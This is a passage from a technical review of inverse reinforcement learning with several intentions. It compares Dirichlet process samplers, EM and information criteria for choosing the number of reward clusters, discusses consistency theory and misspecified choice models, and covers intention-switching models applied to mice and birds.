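Choi and Kim first tested the method on a grid of 64 cells with 16 features and three randomly generated rewards. They recorded between 2 and 12 demonstrations per reward, each 40 steps long, and compared the sampler with EM at K = 3, 6 and 9. The sampler produced better groupings and rewards than EM at all three settings. Since K = 3 is the correct number, a wrong K cannot explain EM's disadvantage there. Choi and Kim attribute EM's variable results to local maxima.

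The same problem appears in their highway experiment, which used three driving styles with three demonstrations each. The table shows averages over ten data sets, with the loss in value measured under the true rewards.

| | Loss in value | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for every demonstration | 0.52 | – |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
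| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst with the correct K. With K = 6, it found 3.1 clusters on average, the same as one version of the Dirichlet process. Its loss of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57, so even the difference from 0.35 is uncertain. These results suggest that the sampler searches better than EM, but they are weak evidence that it is better at finding K, because an analyst could have run EM with a large K and counted the clusters in use.

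Choi and Kim do not state which α they used. At α = 1, the expected number of clusters for nine demonstrations under the prior is 2.8, so an answer near three would be unsurprising even without the data. However, the sampler put almost every demonstration in the right group, which the prior alone could not have achieved.

Their last test used recordings of four people playing the video game Mario Bros., three from each player. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the second player only collected coins, the third only killed enemies, and the fourth rushed to the end of the level. The sampler found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert's and gave one of the enemy killer's recordings a cluster of its own. EM used three clusters whether K was 4 or 8, even after 100 restarts.

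Both methods therefore missed the number of players by one. The adjusted Rand index, computed from the published assignments, is 0.63 for the Dirichlet process and 0.33 for EM. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's recording as an error. The two rewards for the enemy killer both have a weight of 1 on killing enemies, but the weight on coins is −1 in one and −0.42 in the other. The second cluster has only one recording, so it is hard to tell whether this difference reflects a different intention or chance.

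### Neural rewards with a shared base

Choi and Kim define each reward as a weighted sum of features. Bighashdel and colleagues replaced this sum with a neural network a year before they published EM-GAIL. A shared base of five hidden layers computes new features from the features of a state, and each intention has its own linear function that maps the new features to a reward. Opening a new cluster adds only one linear function. All demonstrations help train the base, so a small cluster does not need enough data to train a whole network.

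A full Bayesian treatment would have to sample the weights of the network, which Bighashdel and colleagues consider impractical. They sample the grouping and estimate the rewards by gradient ascent, in two versions of EM:

- *Stochastic EM* computes a demonstration's responsibilities for all existing clusters and one new cluster, using the restaurant weights. It then draws one assignment from these probabilities and updates the network.
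- *Monte Carlo EM* proposes one cluster by the restaurant rule and accepts or rejects it as Choi and Kim do. It has to solve the decision process for a new cluster only when it proposes one.

Monte Carlo EM takes less time per round, but stochastic EM needs fewer rounds and was faster overall.

The researchers tested both versions on Choi and Kim's grid and on two larger worlds of 1,024 cells, where the reward depends on combinations of nearby colours. Both had lower losses than the 2011 algorithm and Choi and Kim's method, especially in the larger worlds. Neither of those two methods can represent such rewards as a weighted sum of the given features, so the advantage comes at least partly from the neural network.

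A second experiment isolates the effect of K better, because all its methods use the same kind of network. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number of intentions from one to six, with 16 demonstrations of eight steps for each. They compared the two adaptive versions at α = 1 with versions that fixed K at 2 or 5. Setting K too low or too high increased the loss, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. This is reasonable evidence that adapting K is better than guessing it, but the researchers did not compare a Dirichlet process with fitting several values of K and choosing among them.

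They also varied α with three true intentions and 48 demonstrations. Higher values of α gave more clusters, and the loss was lowest for α between 0.5 and 1. Under the prior, the expected number of clusters is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, so the best settings were ones whose prior was already close to the true number. That may be a coincidence, but the number of clusters clearly depended on α, which is not surprising given that the demonstrations were only eight steps long.

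### A penalty in place of α

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, take the idea of an open number of clusters from the Dirichlet process but turn the problem into a single optimisation. Maximum entropy IRL chooses the most random distribution over whole trajectories that still matches the observed feature counts. Arora and colleagues do this for each cluster and add a term for the mixture weights ρ_k:

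$$\sum_{k} \rho_k \log \rho_k$$

The algorithm maximises the total. This term is 0 for a single cluster, −0.69 for two equal ones and −1.39 for four, so it favours fewer clusters. Two clusters with weights of 95% and 5% give −0.20, so adding a rare intention lowers the term less than adding a common one. The objective has no α. The term has a weight of one relative to the rest, and a different weight could lead to a different number of clusters.

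The test simulated a robot arm sorting onions in two ways. The arm either picked up and inspected each onion, or rolled several at once and removed the ones that looked bad. The method found two clusters in most runs but only one in a few, so the penalty may sometimes have merged two real intentions. Each result is based on five runs.

Arora and colleagues report lower losses with their new method than with Choi and Kim's, and much lower losses than with EM. The practical difference between the first two was small. With the inspecting technique, the robot removed 3 of 12 blemished onions after learning with the new method and 2 with Choi and Kim's. With rolling, it removed 6 and 5, respectively.

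### How long does the sampler have to run?

Even with a good prior, a sampler gives the right answer only if it runs long enough. A small preprint by Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, shows how uncertain the result can be. They built a sampler based on Choi and Kim's model and tested it in ObjectWorld, a grid of 100 cells with coloured objects. The reward has 16 features that record the colours of the nearest objects.

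In the first experiment, ten 20-step demonstrations came from an agent that liked red and disliked blue, and ten came from an agent with the opposite tastes. With α = 5, the sampler found two clusters and grouped every demonstration correctly after 500 sweeps, each of which updates every assignment and every reward once. The prior probability of two clusters is only 0.04% at this α, so the behaviour must have been strong evidence for two clusters.

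It was also an easy case. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so one agent looked for red objects and the other avoided them. The only competing method fits a single reward, so its adjusted Rand index (ARI) is always 0.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also tried several values of α with 300 sweeps, all with the same random seed:

| α | Clusters found (true number 2) | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.46 |
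| 3 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.55 |

None of these runs found two clusters, and the best grouping had four. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the difference from the main experiment to the number of sweeps. But they also report that the main run reached two clusters within about 250 sweeps, so a run with the same α, step size and seed would also have had two at sweep 300, unless it left that state and came back. The runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the seed. The same α gave three clusters in the table, so the paper's conclusion that α = 5 "robustly recovers" two is too strong.

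The learned rewards in the successful run were also less accurate than the grouping. With all reward vectors scaled to length one, the average distance between a true reward and the nearest learned one was 1.355. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart, so the learned rewards had little in common with the true ones. Part of this error may be harmless, because a weight on a colour that is missing from the grid cannot affect behaviour. Even so, the error contradicts the paper's description of the rewards as accurately recovered.

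The second experiment added an agent that liked black, for a total of 30 demonstrations. According to the abstract, the sampler found three clusters in all runs. But in the detailed analysis, Katupilla and Lakshminath describe a run that had three clusters only between sweeps 150 and 250, because it repeatedly merged the agents that liked blue and black. This run used the only one of 20 random grids that contained all three colours, and its ARI was 0.48. On the original grid the ARI was 0.58, and raising α to as much as 15 did not improve it.

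Merging two of three groups of ten while keeping the third intact would give an index of 0.55. Other groupings can produce similar scores, but the published values fit the analysis better than the claim in the abstract. Katupilla and Lakshminath blame the overlap in behaviour, which limits any method that tries to tell intentions apart. The sampler could also be partly responsible, since the chain reached three clusters for a while. Several long runs from different starting points would help distinguish the two explanations.

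The paper also contributes a parallel version, which divides the demonstrations among several processors and combines the clusters after each sweep. Two clusters count as the same only if their reward weights agree to within 0.000001. Each processor changes the rewards randomly and independently, so copies of the same cluster soon fail this test. With eight processors, the sampler ran 4.8 times faster, but the index fell to 0.14. With 16, it reported 16 to 18 clusters for 20 demonstrations, and the index fell to 0.035. This flaw comes from how the program combines clusters and has nothing to do with the Dirichlet process. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest having one central process update all the rewards.

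### Why sampling is slow

As in EM, every new reward requires solving the decision process again, which takes 100 passes of value iteration in the 2026 sampler. Each sweep draws a possible new reward for every demonstration and proposes a change to every cluster's reward. With 20 demonstrations and two clusters, the sampler solves the decision process 22 times per sweep, or 11,000 times in 500 sweeps, even if it stores the policies of existing clusters. The main run took 134 seconds, which is acceptable for a grid of 100 cells.

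The sampler may also need many sweeps, because to open a useful new cluster it has to draw a reward at random that explains a demonstration reasonably well. With 16 independent, normally distributed weights, the chance of a draw within 45 degrees of a given reward is about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 4 for two weights. The chance of a useful draw is often better than this, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour and some features may not matter, but it still falls as features are added.

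In Choi and Kim's version, the sampler draws a new reward only when the Chinese restaurant process proposes a new cluster. With 20 demonstrations and α = 1, that happens about once per round.

Moving one demonstration at a time also makes it hard to split or merge large clusters. If one cluster contains ten demonstrations of each of two intentions, the first demonstration can leave only if there is a new reward that suits it better than the cluster's compromise between the two intentions. The others with the same intention can then follow one by one. Statisticians have developed moves that split or merge whole clusters in one step, and Katupilla and Lakshminath list them as future work.

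Continuous control tasks make both problems worse. A robot arm has infinitely many possible states, so a program cannot list action values in a table and has to approximate them, often by training a neural network. For a Bayesian method on a two-jointed arm, 500 iterations would take 2.6 years at the speed Mone and colleagues estimated.

Some methods avoid planning. Choi and Kim used a model-free reward learner for Mario Bros, where they had only a simulator. EM-EDM, a method in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, clusters demonstrations in large continuous state spaces without further interaction with the environment, but it uses EM instead of a Dirichlet process.

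Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, consider that Bayesian IRL may be intractable even for moderately sized finite-state problems. They prefer to set the number of intentions by hand because this lets researchers choose how finely to distinguish intentions. That is a good reason for describing behaviour at a chosen level of detail, but it does not help someone who wants to learn the number from the data.

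### What the prior offers in return

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that choosing α is a smaller commitment than choosing K. Orbanz and Teh (2010) explain that the approach treats model selection as inference, and the number of clusters adapts to the complexity of the data. Fixing K at 2 rules out a third intention whatever the demonstrations contain, whereas setting α to 1 still allows one cluster or ten, depending on the data. An analyst can also put a prior on α and estimate it with the rest of the model, as Katupilla and Lakshminath propose for future work. The number of clusters would then depend less on any single value, although the analyst must still choose the prior.

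The method can also carry uncertainty about K into its predictions. For the white storks, the BIC favoured four rewards over three by odds of only about 2.4 to 1, but using the four-reward model alone treats that number as certain. A sampler would average predictions made with three and four clusters, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This works only if the chain moves freely between the alternatives, because a chain stuck at three clusters would give three an estimated probability of 1. Even with a chain that moves freely, the 2021 algorithms do not offer the full benefit, because they keep a single estimate of each reward.

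Allowing for a new cluster remains useful after training. Suppose a surveillance system has learned one common intention from 500 recordings, and α is 1. Before the system sees the next recording, the probability that it shows a new intention is 0.2%. If the recorded behaviour is 1,000 times as probable under a new reward (averaged over the base distribution) as under the known one, the probability of a new intention rises to 67%. The 2011 algorithm would assign the same recording to the known intention with a probability of 100%.

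## Does more data lead to the true number?

An estimate of K is consistent if the probability that it equals K\*, the number of intentions that generated the data, approaches 1 as the number of demonstrations grows. Identifiability is necessary for consistency but not sufficient, because a method can still choose the wrong number when the data determine K\*.

Statisticians have proved that some of the usual methods are consistent and that others are not. Nearly all the proofs of consistency require the component model to have exactly the right form. In IRL the component is a model of how people or animals choose, and nobody believes it is exactly right.

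### Why a growing penalty works

With fewer intentions than the true number, K\*, even the best-fitting model gives new demonstrations too little probability on average, so its log likelihood falls behind that of the model with K\* intentions in proportion to n, the number of demonstrations. With more than K\*, the extra intentions can fit only chance patterns, and under suitable conditions they improve the log likelihood by a bounded amount. A penalty that grows without limit, but more slowly than n, therefore eventually exceeds the gain from adding extra intentions but not the gain from reaching K\*.

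Christine Keribin proved in 2000 that this argument holds for mixtures. Her conditions include independent observations, a bounded range of parameters and a known upper limit on the number of components. The penalty must also grow without limit but more slowly than the sample size n, as the BIC's does because it is proportional to log n. The AIC's penalty does not grow with n, so a chance improvement in fit can exceed it however large the sample is.

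For the two groups of walkers who pass three forks, the real gain soon far exceeds the penalty. With 1,000 walkers, the gain is about 180 points, while the BIC penalty for the second intention is only 13.8.

### Surplus intentions and the singular BIC

The BIC is consistent for mixtures even though its usual derivation fails for them. That derivation approximates the average likelihood over all parameter values by assuming that the log likelihood has a single peak, curved in each of the d parameter directions. The width of the peak shrinks like 1/√n in each direction, so the share of parameter values that fit well shrinks like n^(−d/2). Multiplying the logarithm of this share by −2 gives the penalty d log n.

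With a surplus intention, the likelihood has a ridge instead of a peak, because the extra intention can copy a real one with any split of the weight between them, or have zero weight and any reward. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) points out that the Fisher information, which measures the curvature of the likelihood, is then singular, so the quadratic approximation behind the BIC is no longer valid.

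On a ridge, more parameter values fit well, so the average likelihood falls more slowly than the BIC implies. The two-intention model of the walkers has three parameters, which gives a factor of n^(−3/2) under the BIC. With uniform priors and one true intention, the factor is only n^(−3/4). The overall rate of left turns must still be close to the true rate, which contributes n^(−1/2). But a small gap between the two intentions affects the distribution of the data only through its square, so the gap contributes n^(−1/4), and the weight contributes nothing.

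The correct penalty therefore depends on K\*, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC avoids this circularity by computing the penalty under each possible smaller number of intentions and averaging, with more weight on the numbers that the data support. For the 40 walkers, where the BIC narrowly favoured one intention, the singular BIC gives odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favour of two. Both penalties grow like log n, so the correction matters for moderate samples but not in the limit. Applying it to IRL would require the exponents for mixtures of soft-optimal policies, which depend on the environment and the reward features.

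### Small clusters that keep appearing

A Dirichlet process with a fixed concentration parameter α is not consistent for the number of components. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives the simplest proof. The data come from one standard normal distribution, and the model is a Dirichlet process mixture of normals with the correct variance. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0.

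The reason is easiest to see with n demonstrations that all share one intention. Compare putting them all in one cluster with moving one of them to a cluster of its own:

1. Under the restaurant rule, moving one particular demonstration multiplies the prior probability of the grouping by α/(n − 1). This is tiny for large n, but there are n demonstrations to choose from, so the total is about α.
2. The move also multiplies the likelihood by a ratio, namely the demonstration's average probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the shared reward. The ratio is above 1 for unusual demonstrations and below 1 for typical ones. Its average over many demonstrations is 1.
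3. The posterior odds of "one demonstration apart" against "all together" therefore stay near α, however large n becomes.

Splitting off two demonstrations adds about α/2 to the odds against a single intention, splitting off three adds about α/3, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. At α = 1, the terms for clusters of up to ten demonstrations already bring the odds to 2.9 to 1.

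A longer paper by the same two statisticians, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the result to other true numbers and to many families of distributions. For any fixed α, the posterior probability of the true number does not converge to 1. The paper also covers observations from a finite set. Demonstrations of fixed length come from a finite set when the environment has finitely many states and actions, and a Boltzmann policy gives every possible path a positive probability. The theorem therefore appears to apply directly to Choi and Kim's sampler.

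The extra clusters do little harm to prediction, because they are small and the estimated distribution of the data still converges to the true one. Miller and Harrison therefore blame misuse of the Dirichlet process rather than the process itself. Many users ignore tiny clusters when they count. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) suggests that merging similar clusters and dropping small ones can restore some consistency. In a finite sample, though, dropping small clusters also removes rare intentions, such as the two threats among 500 surveillance recordings.

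### Three ways to repair the prior

The most direct fix is to put a prior on K itself. In a mixture of finite mixtures, the model first draws K from a distribution over all positive whole numbers, then draws K mixture weights and K rewards. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that such a model is consistent if the components have the right form and the mixture is identifiable.

This prior makes tiny clusters rare. With two intentions and a uniform prior on their weights, the first intention is equally likely to have produced any number of the n demonstrations, from 0 to n. The probability that exactly one demonstration has a different intention from the rest is then 2/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) develops this model. The model has its own restaurant rule, in which the weight of a new table shrinks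 as customers arrive, so it could replace the Dirichlet process in a sampler like Choi and Kim's. Opinions differ on how hard the model is to compute. Miller and Harrison found the two samplers nearly identical, while *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* calls mixtures of finite mixtures notoriously harder to compute.

A second fix keeps the Dirichlet process but puts a prior on α, as many users already do. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can make the number of clusters consistent in cases where any fixed α fails. As the data accumulate, the posterior for α concentrates near 0, and the prior support for each extra cluster falls roughly like 1/log n. Going from a thousand observations to a million only halves that support.

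The theorem also requires every component to have the same shape on a bounded interval, and the intervals of different components must not overlap. But intentions in IRL always overlap under a Boltzmann policy. The prior must also favour small values of α. For a single uniform component, the published proof allows an exponential prior only if its mean is at most 1/38, or about 0.026, far below the values of 1 and 5 in the IRL experiments.

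The third repair sets K too high and lets the surplus intentions lose their weight. Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen proved in 2011 that this works under strong regularity conditions if the prior favours unequal weights enough. If it favours equal weights, the surplus components become copies of real ones. Outside reward learning, *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) reports both outcomes from fitting three components to data from two causal processes. The third component either lost its responsibilities or learned the same causal graph as another. To count the intentions, an analyst must still decide how little weight makes an intention empty.

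### From independent draws to demonstrations

These theorems are about independent observations, mostly from standard families such as the normal distribution. The steps within a demonstration are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. But a whole demonstration can serve as one observation, as in Zhu and colleagues' BIC. If the demonstrators are independent and the demonstrations are long enough to identify the mixture, much of the theory should still apply.

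Nobody seems to have published that step for mixtures of rewards. Zhu and colleagues support their use of the BIC with simulations. The closest result may be for panel data, such as records of the same firms over several years. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood is consistent for mixtures fitted to such data, even when the model has too many components. The proof excludes weights and variances close to zero because they would make the likelihood ill-behaved. A proof for IRL would need similar restrictions, because the reward of a small cluster can grow without bound.

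### When the component has the wrong shape

All these guarantees assume that the component model is correct. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, put a prior on K, the repair that works best when the model is correct. They prove that when the component model is slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow, so the estimate keeps increasing.

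Suppose the data come from two groups whose distributions are slightly more peaked than the normal curve. Two normal components cannot reproduce this shape exactly, but three come closer, and four closer still. With few observations, the difference is too small to detect, and two components look best. But any fixed number of components leaves some minimum error, which becomes detectable with enough data. The posterior then shifts to a larger number with a smaller error.

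The theorem mainly assumes that mixtures of the assumed components can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely, and that the component family is well behaved, which includes identifiability for any number of components. Normal distributions with unknown means and variances qualify.

Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to simulated data from two groups, using 50 to 10,000 observations. As the data grew, the posterior for the number of components, K, concentrated on two when the groups were normal, but moved to higher values when they followed the more peaked Laplace distribution. With gene measurements from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types at 100 cells, then rose as they added more. Capping K does not help, because the posterior then usually concentrates on the cap.

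A simple modeling error can produce extra components. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) describes a test with four clusters in which all the methods found five. The fitted models wrongly assumed that the two measured variables were uncorrelated within each cluster.

### One aim that looks like several intentions

A mixture of rewards can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every walker prefers left and they differ only in how consistently they choose it, with probabilities of going left spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Each walker passes five forks. The analyst's model gives each intention a single probability of going left, which is equivalent to fixing the temperature and letting the rewards take any size.

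With a few dozen walkers, the BIC usually selects one intention. A second intention raises the log likelihood by an average of 0.053 per walker, which outweighs the penalty once there are about 85 walkers. A third adds only about 0.00013 per walker, but this also outweighs the penalty at roughly 85,000 walkers. The walkers' aims don't change as the sample grows, and the additional intentions only describe differences in consistency that the choice model left out.

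The number of intentions in this example does not grow without limit, because three intentions reproduce the distribution of five turns exactly. In general, walks with N forks need (N + 1)/2 intentions, rounded up, so 29 forks would need 15. Cai and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to demonstrations of fixed length, which cannot identify arbitrarily many components. Instead, the number of intentions has an upper limit that depends on the length of the recordings, not on the number of aims.

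Longer demonstrations also expose smaller differences between people. Suppose 20 walkers go left 80% of the time and another 20 go left 78% of the time. The BIC would on average separate the two groups once each walker has passed about 1,200 forks. For most purposes the groups have the same aim, and the BIC separates them only because they were watched for so long.

A wrong choice model does not always inflate K. Some people might alternate between left and right turns. In any mixture of walkers with constant turn probabilities, two successive turns match at least half the time, so adding intentions cannot reproduce alternation. The model would be badly wrong, but the BIC would not favor adding intentions.

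This may explain why the BIC selected fewer rewards for the storks when the model had one temperature than when it had three, although the cruder model might be expected to need more rewards to compensate. With rewards of a fixed size, adding another did little to make up for a missing temperature.

The temperatures could themselves be patches for things the model leaves out. Zhu and colleagues found that storks with higher fitted temperatures tended to fly ahead of others in the same reward group. On a scale from 0 (last) to 1 (first), each one-unit increase in temperature was associated with a position 0.49 higher (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.85). They relate this to earlier observations that birds in front search for rising air, while followers use the leaders' movements as cues. The model doesn't include other birds, so some of what it treats as randomness may be a response to the flock.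 It also keeps each bird's reward and temperature fixed for a whole season and ignores the weather.

Data from human demonstrators raises similar doubts. People with the same objective can differ in how far ahead they plan and how much effort they put into a decision. A mixture that does not model these differences can represent a short-sighted planner as someone with a different reward. Mone and colleagues assume in their problem statement that every demonstration comes from an optimal policy. That is reasonable for their simulated robots, whose policies they trained for the purpose, but it will not hold for recordings of drivers or students.

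### Allowing for a known error

If the choice model is only approximately right, a method should not treat every detectable error as evidence for another intention. In 2019, Miller and Dunson proposed coarsening as a way to avoid this. A coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data as an ordinary posterior does.

In practice this amounts to raising the likelihood to the power c/(c + n), where c is a number the analyst chooses, so the data never count for more than c observations. For the walkers with one aim and varying consistency, the BIC would select one intention at c = 50, however many walkers there were. At c = 1,000 it would select two, and adding a third would never improve the BIC.

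Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, credit coarsening with good results in many cases, but add that it has no formal guarantee for the number of components and can fail in simple situations. It is also slow, because finding a suitable c may take dozens of sampling runs. Their own criterion works with fits that the analyst already has:

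1. For each K, use the responsibilities to divide the data among the components.
2. For each component k, measure the discrepancy D_k between its share of the data and the distribution that the model assigns to it.
3. Ignore discrepancies up to a tolerance δ and add up what is left:

$$\mathrm{loss}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, D_k - \delta)$$

4. Choose the smallest K with the lowest loss.

Setting a tolerance for the discrepancy could help. In an example where each walker passes three forks, if all walkers prefer left but with varying consistency, a single intention has a discrepancy of about 0.017 per walker. If half go left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.3, the discrepancy is about 0.085. A tolerance of 0.05 gives one intention for the first population and two for the second, and adding walkers would not change either number.

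Li and colleagues prove that the criterion finds the true number, given enough independent observations, if two conditions hold. The tolerance must match the real error of the component model, and every mixture with too few components must be further from the truth than that error can explain. So the theorem does not apply if the choice model's errors are as large as the differences between intentions.

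The tolerance has to be chosen. In a test on blood cell measurements, Li and colleagues tuned it on six data sets that experts had labelled by hand, then applied it to six others. On average, the criterion was as accurate as coarsening and took 2 hours instead of 30, though a simple rule of thumb, which stops adding clusters when they no longer reduce the spread much, did slightly better than both. On 80 sets of mouse cells, the typical estimate was two clusters too high with one measure of discrepancy and one too low with another.

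For IRL, researchers could estimate the tolerance from people whose aims they know, such as drivers given a destination. Nobody seems to have tried this. Long demonstrations would make step 2 difficult, because the standard estimator of the discrepancy is less accurate for observations with more dimensions, and a recording of several hundred steps has many dimensions. The tolerance estimated from drivers who follow instructions would also have to hold for drivers who choose their own destinations.

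## How is the number chosen when intentions change within a demonstration?

A thirsty mouse in a maze may run to the water, drink, and then go back to its nest. A method that assigns one intention to each demonstration must fit one reward to the whole trip. If every mouse makes the same trip, the method has no basis for forming more than one group, even though each mouse had two aims. To find both aims, a model needs K rewards and a rule for switching between them within a demonstration.

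When people keep one intention throughout, repeated choices by the same person reveal the groups, but when intentions change, the evidence for K comes from how long each one lasts. Suppose a mouse passes the same fork many times and goes left with probability 0.9 under one intention and 0.1 under the other. If it keeps its current intention with probability 0.95 from one passage to the next, two successive choices agree 79% of the time. If it picks an intention at random each time, they agree 50% of the time, the same as for a mouse with one intention and no preference between left and right.

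### How the switching rule affects K

A switching rule that is too simple can make extra intentions look necessary. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) includes a simulated agent with two intentions on a five-by-five grid, heading for a goal and returning to the start. A hidden counter c rises by one each time the agent meets a barrier, and the agent switches intention with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. In a Markov chain, the next intention depends only on the current one, so a chain with two intentions cannot track c. It could with seven copies of each reward, one for each count from zero to six, if the switching probabilities also depended on the agent's position. An analyst would then report up to fourteen intentions, although there are only two different rewards.

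Copies also help when an intention lasts for a typical time. Suppose a mouse always searches for exactly four steps. A chain that leaves the search intention with probability 1/4 at every step gives that duration a probability of 0.11. Using two consecutive copies with the same reward, and leaving each with probability 1/2 at every step, raises it to 0.19. If the data contain enough searches, the better fit will outweigh the penalty for another intention.

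Giving the model memory of past locations can reduce the number of intentions it needs. If a reward depends only on where the mouse is, a reward that draws it to the water also gives it a reason to stay there, so leaving after a drink looks like a new intention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the reward depend on the previous location as well. In the paper's simulation, a single "water" reward is high both for arriving at the water port and for leaving it, so one intention covers both.

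Their simulated agent alternates between this reward and one for being at home, and its location affects when it switches. Ke and colleagues compared four versions of their model on 200 trajectories of 500 steps each. Only one version recovered the rewards accurately. In that version, switching depended on the agent's location and rewards depended on its previous location. The versions that ignored location when switching were also worse at identifying the intention behind each step. A model with the right number of intentions can therefore still learn the wrong ones.

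### Subgoals without a preset number

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How, gives every state-action pair its own assignment. Each intention is a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward, while all other states have a reward of zero. A Chinese restaurant process leaves the number of subgoals open. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state in the demonstrations, compute the action values of an agent that wants to reach that state.
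2. Put all the state-action pairs in one group and draw a subgoal for it from the visited states.
3. For each group, draw a new subgoal, favouring those that make the group's actions probable.
4. Reassign each pair in turn by the restaurant rule, taking into account how probable its action is under each subgoal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and discard the early rounds.

All the planning happens in step 1, so running the sampler longer requires no further planning. Michini and How tested the method on simple examples, where it performed about as well as other IRL algorithms. It also handled tasks that end where they began, which a single reward for reaching one place cannot explain.

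The concentration parameter α influences the number of intentions, as in Choi and Kim's sampler, and no candidate values of K are scored. The same α implies more clusters here because the Chinese restaurant process groups single steps instead of whole demonstrations. With ten demonstrations of 500 steps each and α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 2.9 when grouping demonstrations and 9.1 when grouping steps.

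The algorithm also ignores the order of the steps, so it cannot use how long an intention lasts. Instead, the evidence for several intentions comes from the narrow form of the rewards, because a model needs more rewards when each one must be simpler. For example, if a mouse runs back and forth along a corridor, it moves in each direction half the time at every point. Two subgoals, one at each end, explain this well, but no single subgoal does. A model that allowed any reward could explain the same steps with a single reward that gives the mouse no preference between directions.

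Ignoring order also makes the assignments unstable. If two equally common subgoals favour the same action along a stretch of ten steps, each step is equally likely to be assigned to either one, and the sampled intention changes 4.5 times on average. Zhu and colleagues, who developed hierarchical inverse Q-learning (a different Zhu from the one behind the white-stork analysis), criticise Dirichlet process mixtures for this rapid switching and for creating redundant states. They credit Surana and Srivastava with a 2014 remedy that leaves the number of intentions open and uses a Markov chain that favours staying in the current one.

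Other methods also avoid fixing the number of subgoals or subtasks in advance. Michini, How and Cutler, in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, modified the algorithm to avoid computing optimal value functions. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) use subgoals to predict behaviour in situations the demonstrations did not cover. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats robot manipulation as a sequence of subtasks, with constraints that may apply during only part of a demonstration.

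### Intentions that follow a Markov chain

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) uses the order of the steps but requires K in advance. Zhu and colleagues assume that the intention follows a Markov chain with fixed switching probabilities. They fit it with a version of EM:

1. Choose K. Start with K rewards and with switching probabilities that make each intention likely to persist.
2. For every step, compute the probability of each intention, using the actions before and after it.
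3. Update the switching probabilities to match how often the intentions now seem to follow one another.
4. For each intention, solve one IRL problem in which each step counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to that intention.
5. Repeat from step 2.

They applied the method to recordings from two experiments with mice. In the first, two groups of ten mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group had restricted access to water beforehand. In the second, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had chosen correctly often enough, the water moved to the other spout.

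| Mice | K tried | K chosen | Names of the intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, water-restricted | 1 to 4 | 2 | thirsty, tired |
| Labyrinth, unrestricted | 1 to 4 | 2 | exploring, tired |
| Two spouts | 1 to 5 | 3 | exploitation, disengaged, exploration |

The BIC selected two intentions for both labyrinth groups. But for the water-restricted mice, the likelihood of held-out trajectories kept rising as Zhu and colleagues added intentions. They used those same trajectories to choose the best of ten random starts, so the held-out scores are somewhat too high, and perhaps more so when there are more intentions.

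The BIC may also have favoured a small K because of how HIQL represents rewards. HIQL learns a separate reward value for every action at every node, or 508 values per intention in the labyrinth. If all of them count as parameters and each of the 160 training trajectories counts as one observation, each additional intention adds about 2,600 points to the penalty for its reward alone. A reward with five features would add only about 25. With fewer reward parameters, the BIC might therefore have favoured more intentions for the same mice.

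With the two spouts, Zhu and colleagues considered both two and three intentions reasonable based on the BIC, and chose three because they found the result easier to interpret biologically. They had already fixed the mouse's memory at three trials, after comparing lengths of one to five using a model with a single intention. But a Markov chain over intentions can also carry information from earlier trials, so an extra intention may partly make up for a memory that is too short. Comparing memory length and K together could therefore have given a different answer.

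### What supports the names?

Zhu and colleagues named the intentions after looking at the learned policies. Under "thirsty", a mouse takes the shortest path to the water, and under "tired" it heads for the entrance and stays there. The best independent evidence is that an intention directed at the water appeared only in the water-restricted group, although the model's input did not identify which mice were in that group. The probability of this intention also fell during a trajectory, as one would expect if the mice were drinking.

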